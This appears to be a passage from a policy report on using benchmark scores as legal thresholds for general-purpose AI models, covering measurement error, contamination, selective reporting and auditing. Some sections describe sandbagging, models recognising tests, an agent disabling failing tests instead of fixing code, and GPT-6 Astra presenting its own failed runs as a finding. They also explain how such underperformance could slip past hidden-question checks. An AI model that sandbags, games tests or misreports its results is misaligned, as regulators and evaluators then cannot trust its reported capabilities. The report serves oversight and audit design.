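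Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had already got wrong, so these results don't mean that the best models fail on 14% of all easy tasks. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The study didn't measure whether one person would be consistent over 16 tries.

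A regulator may need either figure, depending on the danger. Someone looking for a working cyberattack can try repeatedly and needs the model to succeed only once, so the score for the best of several tries is more relevant to classification under Article 51. For the risk assessment in Article 55, a safeguard has to work every time, because a model that refuses a dangerous request on 97% of tries offers little protection against a user who keeps asking.

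### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, in October 2026. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

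In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested in this round met the employee standard on any task.

The 17-point gap is large, but it comes from a small number of tasks. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap could then plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. All the tasks also came from one research organisation. The result is good evidence that a tie on the index can hide a real difference, but it doesn't establish that Claude Fable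 5.2 is better at office work in general.

The percentages are easy to misread. Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of those outputs if an employee had submitted them. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its test runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

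Another test from the same month ranked the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks, although they consider it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. Epoch AI chose tasks its employees do regularly, which is also reasonable but produced a different leader.

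### Why people trust the number too much

A score depends on decisions that it doesn't show, so it can look like a property of the model alone. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down an earlier edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. If a regulator had made Claude Fable 5.1 the reference model, GPT-6 Astra would have been above the threshold on the general index and below it on the software index, though both thresholds would have looked equally exact.

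The scale of the index is also a choice. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and explains that a score is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models. Because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, a model's score can change even if nobody has retested that model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's analysis and 166 in the October newsletter by Mantell and Stewart. New test results may explain part of the change, but the model would have fallen below a legal threshold of 165 on the first score and above it on the second.

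A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in legal duties. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete half the time. At that rate, a two-point gap corresponds to a factor of 2^(2/5), or about 1.3. One model might have a time horizon of three hours and the other four. If the threshold fell between their scores, only the second model's provider would have to meet the duties in Article 55.

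An official who has to justify a decision may also trust a score too much because it is convenient. "The model scored 166" is easy to write and hard for a non-specialist to dispute, whereas a judgement that the model seems comparable with the leading models is easier to question. The Joint Research Centre warns of a "false sense of certainty" in tests of fairness and bias. Capability tests could create the same problem if officials treat the score as the legal question itself.

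### Wrongly exempt or wrongly burdened

A misleading score can lead to two opposite mistakes. A regulator may exempt a model that has high-impact capabilities, or impose duties on one that doesn't. Different faults in a test tend to produce different mistakes:

| Fault | Effect on the score | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Testers don't bring out the model's best performance | Too low | Wrongly exempt |
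| The test omits the model's strongest ability | Too low | Wrongly exempt |
| The model can use a shortcut, as with the chest drains | Too high | Wrongly burdened |
| The model saw the questions in training | Too high | Wrongly burdened |

Specialised models are especially easy to exempt by mistake. Epoch AI notes that they may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

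People are also more likely to notice when a threshold wrongly covers a provider than when it wrongly exempts one, because a provider that has to pay for unnecessary evaluations has a strong reason to complain and an exempt provider has none. The public may learn of a wrongful exemption only after an incident. If the Commission judged a threshold by the complaints it received, it would hear mostly about excessive burdens and might raise the threshold when it should lower it.

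How cautious to be depends on the relative cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model has high-impact capabilities, E the cost of wrongly exempting it and B the cost of wrongly burdening it. Imposing the duties has the lower expected cost when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × B, which means:

**p > B / (B + E)**

If wrongly exempting a model is nine times as bad as wrongly burdening one, the regulator should impose the duties whenever p is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should impose them only when p is above 50%. How bad each error is depends on how much harm people are willing to risk and how much they value cheaper or faster development. Benchmarks can't determine this, so setting a threshold is a political decision even when the measurement is perfect.

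### Do different benchmarks agree?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the choice of test often matters less than critics suggest, because good models tend to do well on everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. The study grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and compared how each one ranked the models.

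They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D, the correlation is 0.8.

The capability benchmarks support the defence. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as closely correlated as rankings on two tests of the same capability. This is a problem for researchers who want to measure reasoning separately from knowledge, but it is reassuring for a regulator that wants a rough measure of general capability, because replacing one test with another may not change the rankings much.

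Model rankings on two safety benchmarks were often only weakly correlated, even when both were supposed to measure the same thing, so a model could look safe on one and unsafe on the other. Some tests also seem to measure something other than what they are named for. Accuracy on the social-bias test BBQ, for example, was more closely correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that this score is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

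Even the agreement on capability may not be enough for a legal threshold, which requires the tests to agree about the models near the top. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank a very small model below a very large one.

If the scores of 100 models on two tests followed a bell curve with a very high correlation of 0.9, only about seven of the ten best models on the first test would be among the ten best on the second. If the law covered the top ten, the choice of test would therefore decide the status of about three models on each list. A high correlation between tests helps separate weak models from strong ones, but it is much less useful for deciding exactly where the strong ones begin.

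### Is a rough screen good enough?

A test can be too inaccurate to certify a model but still useful for choosing which models to examine. Suppose 10 of 100 models have high-impact capabilities, and a cheap benchmark flags 9 of those 10 but also 18 of the other 90. Only a third of the 27 flagged models have these capabilities, so it would be unfair to impose duties on all 27 based on the benchmark alone. If the regulator instead examined only the flagged models in detail, it would avoid 73 examinations and miss one capable model.

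This defence applies if a high score leads to a closer look or to a presumption that the provider can realistically rebut. It is weaker if a high score triggers the full duties at once, or if a low score permanently ends the process, as DeepSeek-R1's faulty run would have done. A regulator could reduce the risk of wrong exemptions by also examining a few low-scoring models, chosen at random or because of other evidence.

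### Experts make mistakes too

The alternative to a benchmark is usually human judgement, which isn't very consistent either. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two reviewers separately assessed 46 of the papers. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.524. For a question with two possible answers, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The reviewers were specialists answering fixed questions about published papers, which should be easier than judging whether a new AI model could cause a disaster.

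Experts also write the benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues closely audited 251 families of questions that people had found easy enough to solve, and removed 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. An expert panel would therefore be a poor replacement for testing, and an unaudited benchmark also relies on fallible expert judgement.

A benchmark does make some of those mistakes easier to find. If the questions, answers and scoring program are open to inspection, a provider can show that the answer to a particular question is wrong, and anyone can recalculate the scores. It is harder to correct a panel member's general impression that a model is dangerous. But a panel can notice when a result makes no sense, such as a leading reasoning model in 31st place, and ask for another run before the result has legal effect. Eriksson and colleagues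 conclude that benchmarks can't yet be the only or even the main source of the assurances policymakers want, and recommend also using other methods such as red-teaming.

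## What happens to scores once obligations depend on them?

A badly designed test can mislead a regulator even if nobody tries to influence the result. Once a legal duty depends on the score, providers also have a reason to change the score without changing what the model can do. A company looking for customers wants a high score, while one hoping to avoid the duties in Article 55 wants a score just below the threshold.

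### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns usually break down once people use them "for control purposes". The usual, shorter form of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a popular AI ranking, quotes both versions.

Suppose the abilities of a group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between score and ability is then 10/√(10² + 3²), or 0.96. If providers also shift their scores by amounts unrelated to ability, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation falls to 10/√(10² + 3² + 10²), or 0.69, although the test is the same. If they all shifted their scores by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.96. *Uncheatable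 Eval* (2026) similarly notes that leaked test questions can inflate scores without changing the order of a leaderboard.

A legal threshold is unlikely to produce such an even shift. In marketing, a provider benefits from every extra point. Under a legal threshold of 80%, a provider benefits from lowering a model's score from 82% to 79%, but lowering it further to 60% would lose customers and bring no further legal benefit. The incentive to lower scores is therefore strongest for models near the threshold, whose classification is already the least certain.

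### Test questions in the training data

Contamination usually raises scores, and it can happen by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways it happens. A company may collect the benchmark's files along with the rest of the web, or pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. It may also fine-tune a model on exercises that resemble the test, or deliberately add the test questions to the training data to move up a leaderboard.

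*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four base models, which have only been through pre-training. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a typo ("examble") from HumanEval, the short programming test in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket.

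A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the entire question and its reference answer. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems leaked | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
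| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the last column understates its ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66% in that column, and the model could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But the matching rule also misses some contamination. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with revised reference solutions, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked for ERNIE.

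Leaks of this size would matter in the proposal's formula, where HumanEval has a coefficient of 1.98. A model that could solve 70% of the problems unaided but scored 100% by recalling leaked answers would gain 1.98 × 0.30, or 0.59, while the gap between Mistral Large and the GPT-4o threshold was only 0.05.

Contamination of the reference model causes the opposite error. An extra 10 points on its HumanEval score would raise the threshold by about 0.2, so competitors' capable models with clean training data could fall below it and be exempt.

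Harder questions may be somewhat safer from leaking into training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear there, so the useful information in an old benchmark is concentrated in its hardest questions. The results for ERNIE only partly fit this, because the model reproduced 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions that includes GPQA-diamond, but 0.4% of the broader MMLU-Pro.

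### Rules that the model was never given

Later training can also expose a model to a test. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for coding agents, includes a task to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. A hidden program checks that each of the four voices stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention these ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave all four ranges when it was asked to list its instructions.

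A model might guess these particular ranges, since they are common knowledge among choir singers. The comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is better evidence. K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks solved normally, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. In the earlier audit that the researchers were replicating, Schaeffer and Räuker also found that K3.1 Pro kept following a hidden rule after someone edited the task to contradict it.

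The researchers also compared results on 89 coding tasks with results on modified versions of them. K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are consistent with training aimed too closely at the original tasks, but some modifications may have made the tasks harder.

### Publishing only the best result

A provider can raise its score without any leaked questions by testing several versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Their data covered 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

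The site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

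The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The highest of 27 such ratings would on average be about two standard errors, or 20 points, above the model's true level. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company that tries 27 of them should gain more.

Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models less often than its rivals. This is a reason to be careful with their broader claims about unfair treatment. The test with identical copies is less open to that objection, because chance alone would produce gaps of this size.

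Under a legal threshold, a provider could run a benchmark several times and report its lowest score instead of its highest. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a model averages 82%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A single run has about a 9% chance of falling below 80%, but the lowest of ten runs has about a 62% chance.

### Scoring low on purpose

Eriksson and colleagues note that developers can also make a model score low on particular tests, a practice known as strategic underperformance or sandbagging. Recent models also often recognise tests. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

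A low score can be hard to interpret, and it doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is an example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the same announcement, the company presented a lower score on a hacking test as a safety achievement.

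Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model, and it said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" by doing so, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security-related material from the general training data and security tasks from reinforcement learning, but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code of its choosing.

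In a test that Moonshot designed and ran itself, the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removals solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). If the test does have only 21 tasks, the model's score fell by two tasks after the removals, and chance could easily explain the difference. With 63 tasks, the score would have fallen by six, which is harder to attribute to chance.

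A small difference could still have a large legal effect. If a law had set the threshold at 85% on this test, the removals would have dropped K3.1 Pro below it, while DeepSeek's model would have stayed above it by as little as one task.

### Lost ability or hidden ability?

A test records only what a model does, so two models with different capabilities can get the same score. For example, both could score 81% if one has lost the ability to exploit certain flaws and the other still has it but doesn't use it during the test.

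Whether a model has lost an ability or only refuses to use it matters legally. A refusal is closer to a safeguard, and the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to take a highly capable model out of the systemic-risk category. There is no particular sign that Moonshot was concealing an ability. It announced the removals and published the higher figure itself, which a company trying to hide an ability would have little reason to do.

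Training records could help distinguish the two explanations. If Moonshot's data and logs confirm the removals, a real reduction becomes more plausible. The records would not show how much ability the model lost, because it may have learned similar skills from ordinary code.

A regulator could also run new tests of the same skill. If the model has really lost the skill, its scores should fall on several of them. A low score on only one familiar test would be suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the released model attack simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was the first downloadable model to do about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

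The institute's results are good evidence that K3.1 Pro is still a capable hacker. They don't show whether the data removals worked, because the institute reports no comparison with the version trained on the full data. Moonshot would have to give outside testers both versions to make that comparison possible.

Another check is to give the model a little extra training. If a few examples restore the higher score, the ability was probably still there or close to it. The result is not conclusive, because a model that is already good at programming might learn the missing skill quickly from scratch. But when anyone can download the model, a skill that can be restored with very little training is a risk whether or not the developer removed it.

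The pattern of a model's mistakes can sometimes reveal more than its total score. A model that knows nothing about a subject should get about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If it gets 10% on 200 such questions, it is almost five standard errors below chance, so it probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them. A score near 25% would be much harder to interpret. This check also doesn't work for open-ended tasks like Moonshot's.

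### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipate that providers may try to influence their own benchmark results. They propose forbidding providers from actively training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations.

A ban makes deliberate cheating riskier but would be difficult to enforce. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 55-study review that concluded no detection method is reliable across all types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model. *Benchleaking* could examine ERNIE closely because its base model is public. For most commercial models, the AI Office would have to obtain the base model from the provider.

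The word "actively" also excludes accidental contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a company may delete the exact test questions and still train on paraphrases, partial solutions or synthetic data derived from them. A provider could therefore obey the ban and still have an inflated score. Providers usually have little reason to look for contamination in their own data and report it, but they would have one if an inflated score put their model above the threshold.

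Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate cheating, since a message or instruction may show what the company intended. They are less likely to expose accidental contamination, because staff may not know about it.

The proposal's fixed protocol makes it harder to get a low score by choosing poor settings. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider such manipulation unlikely on the question-and-answer tests, where they specify the procedure in detail, but admit it may be easier on agent benchmarks. The protocol has no rule against repeating a whole test until the reported average is low enough.

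Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every result and limit how many versions a company can test privately, for example to three at once. A regulator could adapt this by requiring providers to register each official test before it starts and submit all the results. The regulator would also have to identify the exact version tested, because on Chatbot Arena nothing guaranteed that the ranked version was the one the public could use.

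### How much would hidden questions reveal?

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could keep some test questions secret. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult hidden ones, the provider may have trained it on the public set. If it does much worse on the public questions, the provider may have lowered that score on purpose.

Comparing scores on public and hidden questions works well for detecting large distortions. With 200 questions in each set, a model that scores 95% on the public questions and 80% on the hidden ones has a gap of almost five standard errors. But a provider near the threshold may need only a small change. If it lowers its public score from 82% to 79% and still gets 82% on the hidden questions, the gap is less than one standard error. For a gap of 3 points to equal two standard errors, each set would need about 1,400 questions.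 And if the model underperforms across a whole subject, both scores will be low, with no gap between them.

Hidden test questions may not stay hidden, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can record every question the tester sends. On Chatbot Arena, such companies could collect all the questions that users put to their models. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

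The AI Office would therefore need to use each hidden question only once, or run the model where the provider can't see the questions. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, already replace their questions regularly with recently published questions and programming problems. A regulator that did the same would have to show that each new edition was as difficult as the last.

### When the regulator gets a higher score

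If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the methods the provider claims to have used, the regulator's result would take precedence. This is probably the proposal's strongest measure, because a provider that underreports can't be sure the false score will stand. It would also counter a provider that reports only its lowest run.

Hobbhahn and colleagues don't define "substantially" in this rule, though, and a difference of one point can decide the classification of a model near the threshold. The rule also applies only when the provider and the regulator use the same methods, so it doesn't cover cases where the regulator gets a higher score with better tools. If the model itself underperforms, the regulator will get the same low score as the provider. The regulator would need different tests to catch that, like the UK institute's new networks.

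### Does reputation deter low scores?

Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to discourage cheating. Companies use these benchmarks to advertise their models, so a low score would make a product look worse to customers.

This is a reasonable argument for tests of general ability, at least if a provider would have to lower its score a long way. It is weaker near the threshold, since few customers would care whether a model scored 79% or 82%. A company could also advertise a higher score from a more favourable setup. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that two very different scores for one model can both be genuine. Reputation would work better if the regulator published the official score, so that customers could compare it with the advertised one.

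On tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, developers often have a commercial incentive to score low. Security companies may pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, but hardly anyone will choose a model because it can help make a pathogen. A high score on a test of that ability invites bad publicity and closer regulation, while a low one can improve a company's image, as Moonshot's announcement shows. Concern for reputation is therefore least likely to deter falsely low scores on the tests where they could do the most harm.

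## What would an audit of benchmark practice check?

An audit would have to separately check the benchmark, the test run, and the claim that a provider bases on the result, because a fault in any one of them can make the conclusion wrong. For example, a provider could run a good science benchmark correctly, report a score of 79%, and then claim that its model can't help with cyberattacks, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

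| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Main checks | Findings that would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | Questions, answer key, scoring program, notes on how its makers built it | Are the answers right, and do the questions test the ability the law refers to? | Many wrong answers, widely leaked questions, or a test of some other ability |
| The test run | Model version, settings, code and complete logs | Does a rerun give the same score, within the margin of error? | Wrong model or settings, missing logs, faulty scoring |
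| The provider's claim | All runs of the test, other internal evaluations, the provider's own statement | Do the results support the wording? | Omitted results, or a margin of error larger than the distance to the threshold |

Smaller faults matter only when the score is close to the threshold. One wrong answer in a 200-question key changes a score by at most half a percentage point.

### Checking the benchmark

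Eriksson and colleagues argue that benchmarks should face the same demands for transparency as the models they test. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) provides an early checklist for this, with 46 criteria based on earlier research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. The criteria include whether a benchmark's makers defined the ability they wanted to test, involved subject experts, validated the automatic scoring and gave users a way to report mistakes. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. An average of 10 or more counts as reasonably good.

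In an assessment of 24 benchmarks, the average score was 10.8 for design but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers the code and data an auditor would need to rerun them. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and four had scripts that reproduced only some of them, leaving three with a complete script. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Companies were reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

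These scores are two years old, but an auditor could still use the criteria. The average would be a poor basis for a decision because every criterion has the same weight. A benchmark that fully met 45 criteria but got 0 for validated scoring would average 14.7, even if its scoring program regularly marked right answers wrong. A benchmark used as a legal test should be required to have correct answers, working code and reliable scoring, regardless of its other marks.

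Reuel and colleagues describe their checklist as a minimum standard. It doesn't establish construct validity, which they think would take detailed analysis by experts in each field. More recent guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives evaluators some help with this. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability of interest directly, measures something related to it, or predicts a real-world outcome. The question about gas in a sealed flask, for example, measures some physics directly but high-impact capabilities only indirectly.

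The guidance also recommends reading the test questions where possible. A sample may not be enough. If experts check 50 answers and find three wrong, the error rate for the whole key could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. With only 200 questions, checking every answer makes more sense.

A faulty answer key can also distort other measurements. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of whether AI agents can predict their own failures. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some agents looked overconfident because they were sure of correct answers that the key marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their failures.

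### Checking the test run

On 30 January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released draft guidance on running benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2). The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary. NIST accepted comments until 31 March and, as of early December, does not appear to have published a final version. The International Network built on the draft in its own guidance, which it completed in July, according to the UK AISI.

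Both documents are about automated benchmarks, so they are less useful for other kinds of test. For example, the Network's guidance refers readers elsewhere for uplift studies. NIST began a separate consultation on uplift studies in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

Following the International Network's guidance, an auditor would ask for:

- the exact version of the model, and the company that ran it
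- the version of the test code and the wording of the prompts
- the temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off
- the settings that the testers tried and rejected, with their reasons
- the full logs, including each question, reply and scoring decision

The logs can show faults that don't appear in the average score. A model may have found the answers online, or disabled a failing software test instead of fixing the program. It may also have refused some questions, or run out of tokens before answering, as DeepSeek-R1 did in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data.

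An audit should check the scoring separately when another AI model grades the answers. Suppose the grader rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones. A model that answers 81% of questions correctly would then score 0.81 × 0.98 + 0.19 × 0.01, or 79.6%, and fall below an 80% threshold. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader would make the same kinds of mistake each time. The Network therefore recommends comparing a sample of the grader's decisions with human ones.

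Elicitation can also introduce the opposite error, a score that is too high. If testers try 30 prompts and report the one that did best on the test questions, part of its advantage will be luck. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests choosing the prompt and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. On GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, that would leave 40 to 59 for the final score. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error on 50 questions is 5.7 points, twice the error on the full set. For a small benchmark, an auditor would do better to choose the settings on similar questions from another source and keep the whole test for the final score.

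The Network advises evaluators to check that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's own scores or other published results, because a host can accidentally make a model perform worse than it should, for example by storing its parameters with less numerical precision. This check would work badly for a legal threshold. If the developer has understated its score, a weakened model could match that score and falsely reassure the auditor. Comparing the model's answers with those from the version that customers use would be safer.

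An auditor also has to check whether the model saw the questions in training. The simplest way is to test it on new questions, and NIST has started a programme that supplies them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on data that only NIST holds. It will initially focus on large models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It therefore wouldn't yet help with a threshold based on written science questions.

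### How large is the error?

The NIST draft treats the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions as separate sources of error that add together. Repeated runs measure only the randomness.

Suppose two models each average 80% on 100 tasks. The first fails the same 20 tasks every time, so it scores exactly 80% on every run. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. A different set of 100 tasks could easily have given the first model 76% or 84%, but an auditor who looked only at the differences between runs would conclude that its score had no error.

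The Princeton University researchers ran every task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers' argument is strongest for an unsupervised agent, because its users need to know whether it fails on particular tasks or unpredictably on any of them. For a legal threshold, repeated runs also make it harder to report one lucky or unlucky result.

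In February 2026 NIST published a statistical companion, NIST AI 800-3, which uses data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond. It recommends a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and how much of the variation comes from each source. According to its abstract, this method correctly estimates "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider set of questions that the test represents, and measures uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods.

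Before calculating a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data), an auditor would need to know whether the law refers to accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions or on the wider set of questions.

### What each kind of access permits

An auditor who can only query a model, as a customer would, can send it the test questions, vary the wording and settings, and try new questions. This may show that a reported score is wrong, but it usually won't show why.

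A company can also give the auditor a version of the model without safeguards. If a model answers 30% of questions about pathogens correctly with its safeguards on and 75% with them off, refusals account for most of the questions it missed with them on. The higher score is the relevant one for classification under Article 51.

An auditor with access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can train the model a little more to see whether a missing skill quickly returns, or examine its internal activity for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. If the auditor also controls the computers running the model, the provider can't record the questions or substitute another model.

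Internal records and staff can give an auditor information that isn't visible in a model's weights. Test logs can show how many times the company ran a benchmark and which results it left out, so an auditor without them could miss selective reporting. Training records can show whether the company removed the data it claims to have removed, and staff can explain why they chose a particular setting. An auditor who has only the records could still miss a hidden ability in the model.

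A provider may have good reasons to withhold some material, such as trade secrets or personal data. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Brundage argues that AI companies shouldn't assess their own work. The proposal defines four levels of assurance so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor checked. The fourth column below applies these levels to a benchmark score.

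| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could establish about a score | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, some internal information | Whether a rerun gives a similar result | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews | Whether the provider ran its tests as described and picked only favourable results | $1 million or more |
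| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Whether the provider left out a major model or training run | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware and sites, logs that reveal tampering | Whether the result holds even if the provider is trying to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

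The first level seems too weak for a score just below a legal threshold. The company would have a clear motive for deliberate concealment, but the auditor would largely take its statements at face value and couldn't detect such concealment. At the second level, the auditor would repeat some of the company's evaluations and look for deliberate underperformance.

The cheapest of these audits costs at least $300,000, which is 300 times the limit Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for one benchmark run. The comparison is slightly unfair because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. An audit of one test score could be much narrower, but people would still have to read logs and question staff. A regulator would therefore probably reserve it for models near the threshold and a few others chosen at random.

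Companies tend to prefer a more flexible arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, agrees that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. It calls them useful "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when they are.

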